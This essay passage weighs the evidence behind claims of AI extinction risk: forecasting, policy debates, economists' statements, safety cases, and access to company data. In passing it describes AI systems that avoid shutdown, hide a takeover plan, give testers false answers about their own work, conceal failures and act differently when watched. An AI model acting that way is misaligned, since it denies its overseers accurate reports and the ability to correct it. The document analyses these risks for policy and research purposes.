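They have met the stronger demand, for a mathematical model whose conclusion follows by calculation, only for parts of the argument. Ely and Szentes modelled how a market might spread harmful software. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled how pursuing an incomplete goal can do unlimited damage, and Turner and colleagues modelled why staying switched on helps achieve many goals. Nobody can simply join these into one model. For example, Ely and Szentes's machines have no goals, and the model of a robot that avoids its off switch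 includes no economy.

No model of human extinction from AI meets the strongest version of the demand, which requires a fit to data. The cybercrime models, which cover a smaller danger, come closest because researchers can compare their predictions with actual losses each year. Until researchers have done so for a few years, these models also rest mainly on expert judgement.

Researchers could test some of the assumptions much sooner. In Ely and Szentes's model, the outcome depends on how quickly the chance of catching a faulty machine falls as the fault gets smaller. A company could plant faults of different sizes in copies of its own AI systems and count how many its auditors find. A fault that makes 1% too many copies can spread if auditors miss it more than 99% of the time, but it dies out if they catch it 5% of the time.

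## Demands for evidence in the dispute over AI policy

People who argue in public about AI policy seldom mention models like Ely and Szentes's. In September 2026 they argued about an estimate from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI could kill all humans, and that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Many readers wanted to know where the number came from.

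### What supports a percentage

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made the main objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Nothing that has happened closely resembles extinction by AI, so forecasters have no record to work from. They also have no theory as strong as the physics astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path. They are left with personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a judgement those people can't examine.

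A forecaster who defends her judgement by citing a good record on ordinary questions gives little evidence of skill with rare events. The usual scoring method squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome. If she says 60% when the true chance is 70%, the mistake adds 0.01 to her average penalty. If she says 1% when the true chance is one in 10,000, her forecast is a hundred times too high but adds only about 0.0001, so she could overstate every rare danger this badly and still rank among the best forecasters.

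The same objection applies to very low estimates, which nobody can check either. A government doesn't always need a good estimate, because a cheap precaution can be worth taking even at the lowest figure reasonable people give. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore counts heavily against expensive restrictions but hardly at all against cheap measures.

After Hubinger's post, Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complained that when someone like Hubinger says "10%", journalists and other non-technical people assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that the number lends authority to a wild claim. Both are right that the figure sounds authoritative. But Hubinger had written "I personally think", and without the number, readers could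 not have told whether he meant one in ten or one in a million.

Many other researchers give figures like Hubinger's. Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The survey is good evidence against the suspicion that AI companies invented the danger to raise their share prices, but weak evidence that 10% is correct, because the researchers had no more past cases to learn from than Hubinger did.

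Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked for a breakdown instead of a total. Risk analysts sometimes write

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The hazard is the chance of a harmful event, the exposure is what the event could reach, and the vulnerability is the share of the exposure that would be lost. Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody uses AI to release an engineered virus, that the virus could reach 8 billion people, and that it would kill one in a thousand of them. The expected toll is 400,000 deaths. Better vaccines would lower the vulnerability even if nobody could change the hazard. Benthall complains that "AI" is too vague to be a hazard. This criticism is fair to Hubinger's post but less fair to Carlsmith's six steps, which name particular events.

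### Forecasting smaller disasters

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and journalist Tim Harford (2026) wanted forecasts that somebody could check. He describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock made pundits accountable by tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. If a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to check it.

Tetlock now takes part in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast AI disasters of several sizes, starting at the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. According to Harford, the systems put the chance that AI will kill roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5% by 2050.

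People will be able to check forecasts of smaller disasters, and Harford thinks we might learn something from them about larger ones. How much we can learn depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get bigger. Suppose an AI disaster that kills a thousand people has a 50% chance. Reaching a billion deaths takes six tenfold increases. If each increase makes a disaster a third as likely, the chance of a billion deaths is about 0.07%. If each makes it a tenth as likely, the chance is 0.00005%. Nobody knows the right ratio for AI, and a takeover might not fit the pattern at all, since an AI planning one would have a reason to avoid causing smaller disasters first. The project therefore tests forecasts about accidents and crime better than it tests Hubinger's fear of a takeover.

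Harford also doubts that an accurate number would be enough. Planners at a maker of mainframe computers once forecast the world's demand for computing power, measured in instructions per second. They hadn't asked whether the demand would be for mainframes or for laptops and games consoles, so even a perfect forecast would have misled them. Likewise, a government that accepted Hubinger's 10% would need to know the causal mechanism to decide whether to guard laboratories, power grids or the AI companies' own computers.

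### Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker has pressed for better arguments since at least 2023, when he described warnings about AI as chains of abstract reasoning with "one dubious assumption after another". Cowen quoted the remark in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) and said his own view was not far from Pinker's.

In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that audiences reward clever put-downs, and suggested that any bets should concern verifiable predictions. The first of the letter's four arguments was that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow until it becomes omniscience. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about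 the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that he needed only an ordinary comparison. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later systems will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point they will surpass people. He added that the AI systems that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts, often without special training, so a general measure of ability is useful even if intelligence isn't one substance. Alexander also noted that Pinker had doubted in 2022 that larger models would stop failing at simple sums, and in 2023 that AI would improve exponentially. Later models soon handled the sums, and by October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

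Alexander won this exchange about ability. Pinker's point about experiments still holds, but it mainly limits speed, because an AI that needs to run experiments can still run them. The exchange settles less about extinction, because raising the first of Carlsmith's steps, that people can build such systems, from 65% to certainty while leaving the rest unchanged raises the total only from about 5% to 8%. Most of the doubt is about what goals the systems would have and whether people could stop them.

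In November, Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) addressed Alexander's estimate that the chance of extinction by AI was between one in five and one in three. Pinker noted that this was higher than Marco Rubio's chance of winning the 2028 Republican nomination. He opened the piece with a passage from *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped to write, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030 and sends drones after the survivors.

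A story that detailed is almost certainly wrong in its details, but Alexander's estimate covers every route to extinction, so an implausible detail like the drone doesn't refute it. The story doesn't support the estimate either. A better argument against him concerns the comparison with Rubio. Thousands of similar political bets have been settled, so people can check how often candidates priced at 20% win, but nobody can do the same check for extinction.

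### What persuaded Gowers to look again

Timothy Gowers, the mathematician who joined Tsimerman's advisory panel, began as a sceptic and has described how that changed. In January 2025 he discussed extinction with Yudkowsky for three hours in a recorded conversation that was never released. His main argument then was that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill anyone. Gowers sorts arguments into layers, with the objections that occur to people when they start thinking about a subject in the first, the standard answers in the second, and so on. He now places his argument about wants in the first layer. The usual answer to it is that a system trained to complete tasks may act as if it wants things, whatever is going on inside it.

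He changed his mind without relying on a formal model. He had noticed that many intelligent people who had thought about the question for longer disagreed with him. He also admits that he had avoided the question because he feared that believing in the danger would oblige him to act. Then he learned disturbing details of an incident in which attackers used AI to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and he read a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in a day. He remained too uncertain to defend any particular position on the danger.

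Gowers, though a mathematician, did not insist on equations after finding that his objections had answers he hadn't considered. Finding such answers is a good reason to study a question further, but a poor way to estimate a probability. People worried about AI have had years to prepare answers to beginners' objections, and a clever defender can do the same for a false view. The difficulty of estimating probabilities also affects Gowers's calculation that mathematicians would save more than eight million lives on average if they could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. The calculation holds whether the risk is 5% or 50%, but the 0.1 is as much a guess as Hubinger's 10%.

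### Economists who cannot see ahead

In July 2026 a group of economists called for action on AI while admitting that they couldn't predict its effects. Their statement, *We Must Act Now*, is about three sentences long and has more than 200 signatures, including 16 from Nobel laureates. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reprints it in full. The signatories think that if AI becomes radically more powerful, it could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They think it could bring large-scale job losses as well as higher living standards. They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the change now and start building "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer it.

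Cowen's signature, which Axios confirms, shows that he will support some kinds of preparation for economic change before anyone can model it. That preparation is mostly research and planning, and the statement is too general to commit anyone to a particular law. Because the statement concerns the economy and does not mention extinction, signing it doesn't mean he has dropped his demand for a model of extinction.

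The organisers acknowledged how little they knew. In *We Must Act Now* (2026), the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement of the statement, Tom Cunningham compared the situation to "driving in the fog". Another organiser, Anton Korinek, an economist on leave at Anthropic, argued that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Economists don't agree on which jobs AI affects. Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, reports that five competing measures of a job's exposure to AI differ most for telemarketers, tax preparers and writers, which are the jobs people most want to call endangered.

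John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thought this ignorance was a reason to do nothing yet. He objected to having policymakers act "before they have any idea what they're doing". On a Cato Institute podcast, he said that before economists support regulation, they normally require somebody to document a market failure (private dealings that leave people worse off than they need to be) and show that a rule could fix it. That person should also consider how the rule itself might fail. Nobody had done this for AI, he said, "other than 'it could do something'".

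Cochrane's objection is strongest on jobs, which are the statement's main worry. A worker who loses a job to a better machine suffers a real loss, but that isn't in itself a market failure, and farm workers and weavers found other work in the past. He also sees little sign of damage in the overall figures, but those figures might not show it. Erik Brynjolfsson, another of the organisers, has payroll data in which employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI is shrinking by more than 4% a year. If that group were 2% of all workers, a 4% fall would reduce total employment by only 0.08%.

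An economist can describe the market failure for catastrophes without new data. Suppose a company worth £100 billion would earn £2 billion by releasing a system that has a 1% chance of doing £1,000 billion of damage. The expected damage is £10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is at most £1 billion. It therefore expects to gain from the release, while society expects to lose £8 billion. This example answers Cochrane's request for a mechanism. It doesn't establish that the chance is 1%, and if the chance were one in 100,000, society would expect to gain from the release.

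Cochrane expects people to deal with AI's problems as they arise, as they did with aircraft. That works if each accident is small enough to learn from. He also said that economists are terrible at understanding completely new technologies, and called their work on the distant effects of climate change very poor. If so, they may be unable to document a market failure until the damage is done, and his requirement would rule out early action even when it is justified. He has a serious reason to accept that drawback, since he thinks vague fears held back nuclear power and genetically modified crops for a generation.

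Some people who declined to sign made a milder objection. *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* suggests that existing institutions may cope, and asks how many of those who called in 2023 for a pause in large AI experiments still think it would have been a good idea. On the other side, *Economists, mobilize* compares economists' attitude to AI with a family's laughter at a relative who flew home to Britain in gloves and a mask in March 2020. But by then Italian hospitals were full, and an epidemiologist could have shown the family an epidemic curve.

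### Betting on disaster

In August 2026, in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen told people worried about AI to back their views with money by spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options. A put option gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price. Cowen suggested options with a fixed price far below the current market price, which would be cheap now and pay a great deal in a crash. He was answering the science writer Tom Chivers, who expected AI to boost the economy but saw a real chance that it would kill everyone. Chivers thought betting on a fall would lose money in the first case and be pointless in the second.

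Cowen replied that most stories of disaster include a period of panic, when the owner of a put could collect. To those who said that markets are bad at pricing such risks, he replied that the puts must then be a bargain. Both replies are sound, but whether a worried person should buy still depends on the probabilities she assigns. Suppose a put costs £1 and pays £20 if shares crash within a year, and that crashes unrelated to AI have a 4% chance. Those crashes alone would return 80p on average. Someone who sees a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe each year, and thinks half of such catastrophes would begin with a crash that left time to collect, would expect 90p in total, so she can decline to buy without contradicting herself. Someone who sees a 6% chance each year would expect £1.40, and Cowen may fairly ask why that person hasn't bought any.

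Cowen dismissed bets on rising shares because shareholders earn normal returns even if they are wrong about AI. That objection doesn't apply to call options on share indexes, which some people Yglesias knows who worry about AI safety recommend. These options pay only if the market rises sharply and otherwise expire worthless, so their owners are risking money on the claim that AI will be transformative. However, as with Nvidia shares, an optimist might make the same bet.

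Cowen concluded from the lack of buyers that the worriers know deep down that AI "really won't be that bad after all". Some may know this, or they may just have no experience trading options. Either way, he would have learned only about the worriers. Their failure to buy is no more evidence that AI is safe than a smoker's failure to buy life insurance is evidence that smoking is safe.

### Rules that produce evidence

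In law, the demand is usually called evidence-based AI policy, the idea that governments should regulate AI only in response to well-supported findings about its risks. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most expensive AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. He objected partly because the bill wasn't based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing.

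Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell answered this kind of objection in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agree that policy needs evidence, but worry that a high standard of evidence can delay the rules that would produce it. Suppose a regulator will act only after ten documented cases of serious harm. If there are 20 cases a year and companies reveal one of them, the regulator waits ten years, and for most of that time a critic can say there is little evidence of harm. If a law makes companies report cases and 16 come to light each year, the regulator has its ten in under eight months.

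Casper and his co-authors also argue that the available evidence is biased, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers study harms that are familiar or easy to measure. They therefore want governments to begin with rules that produce information, such as requirements to register models, report incidents, allow outside assessments and protect employees who speak up. A panel of experts that Newsom appointed after his veto recommended several of the same measures in June 2025.

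Casper and colleagues compare today's demands for evidence about AI with those of the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the oil industry in the 1980s, which called for more research to delay regulation. The comparison is a reason to check who benefits from a delay, but it doesn't show that the people asking for evidence now are insincere, or that the evidence will turn out as it did for tobacco. The paper's main argument holds without the comparison, because reporting rules cost little and would help whichever side is right. However, a company can't report a failure it hasn't noticed, including any that an AI has concealed.

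### Proving a claim and acting on a suspicion

When an AI system gives testers false answers about its own work, they may suspect scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. But the system may instead have misread the task or played a role that the test suggested. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes and too readily saw human traits in the animals. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that much of the signing copied what the teachers had just signed. The paper calls for proper comparison conditions and a clear theory of what counts as scheming.

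That standard is right for a scientific claim, because other researchers will build on it, but a company deciding whether to release the system next week should use a lower one. Rudner's comparison of poison and belt buckles applies here, since the evidence needed depends on how serious a mistake would be. If a month's delay costs £50 million and would prevent £1 billion of damage by a scheming system, delay is worthwhile once the chance of scheming passes 5%. Testers who put that chance at 30% therefore have grounds to hold the system back, even though they can't yet announce that it schemes.

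People on both sides confuse the evidence needed to prove a claim with the evidence needed to act on it. A critic may show that an experiment fails to prove scheming and conclude that nobody needs to act on the risk. A worried researcher may feel that action is urgent and describe a suspicion as a finding. The researcher's mistake can do lasting damage, because people who learn that the finding was weak will trust the next warning less.

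### Making developers argue for safety

All these demands fall on the people who give warnings, whereas a safety case moves the burden of proof to the developer, who must argue that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The operator makes a claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so that a reviewer can find any weak points.

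*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes four kinds of argument for an AI system's safety. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls such as monitoring would stop it, or that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm. For systems much more capable than people, the developer might eventually rely on the judgement of other AIs that have earned trust. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it fails as systems become more capable. The developer must then rely on controls or trust, and so has to show how a system will behave when it may know it is being watched.

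OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. This does change who must supply the argument. But OpenAI both writes the case and decides whether to accept it, while competing with other companies to release first.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found the Nimrod's safety case full of errors and blamed a general assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. The engineers had been asked to demonstrate that it was safe, and they looked only for reasons to believe it was. Reviewers can guard against this by paying a separate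 team to argue that the system is dangerous.

If a government had to approve each safety case, the burden of proof would have legal force. On the Cato podcast, the host, Ryan Bourne, said that at least two signatories of *We Must Act Now* favour something like this, modelled on drug approval. Cochrane feared censorship and predicted that officials with power over a chatbot's release would first ask it who won the 2020 election. A narrow law could reduce that danger by letting officials consider only a few severe harms, though they might still stretch the definitions.

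Developers face the same difficulty as Cowen's opponents. Nobody has a tested model showing how AI would cause extinction, or one showing that a very capable AI won't. When neither side can meet a strict standard, the side with the burden of proof loses. Companies may then build whatever they like if the burden is on people worried about AI, or nothing if it is on the companies. A standard that somebody can meet, such as requiring the controls to withstand outside testers' attempts to break them for a set period, avoids deciding the matter in advance.

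### Who holds the data

Outsiders who want to test a company's argument need its data. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using Anthropic's internal data, it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. The estimate is directly relevant to several warnings, since faster progress leaves less time to find faults. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too.

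There may be a good reason to withhold the details, since publishing them could increase the danger that METR was measuring, but readers must still take METR's word for its main finding. They would have been worse off without METR, which also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

Critics who ask independent researchers for a model fitted to data are often asking for something only the companies could build. The lack of such a model is then very weak evidence against a warning, just as it is when hardly anyone has tried to build one. It is weaker still when a company cites the lack of evidence but keeps the relevant records private. Governments have handled a similar problem in nuclear power by having international inspectors examine confidential plant designs and report their conclusions without publishing the designs. An AI inspector with the same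 access could report whether anything in the redacted pages would change a reader's mind.
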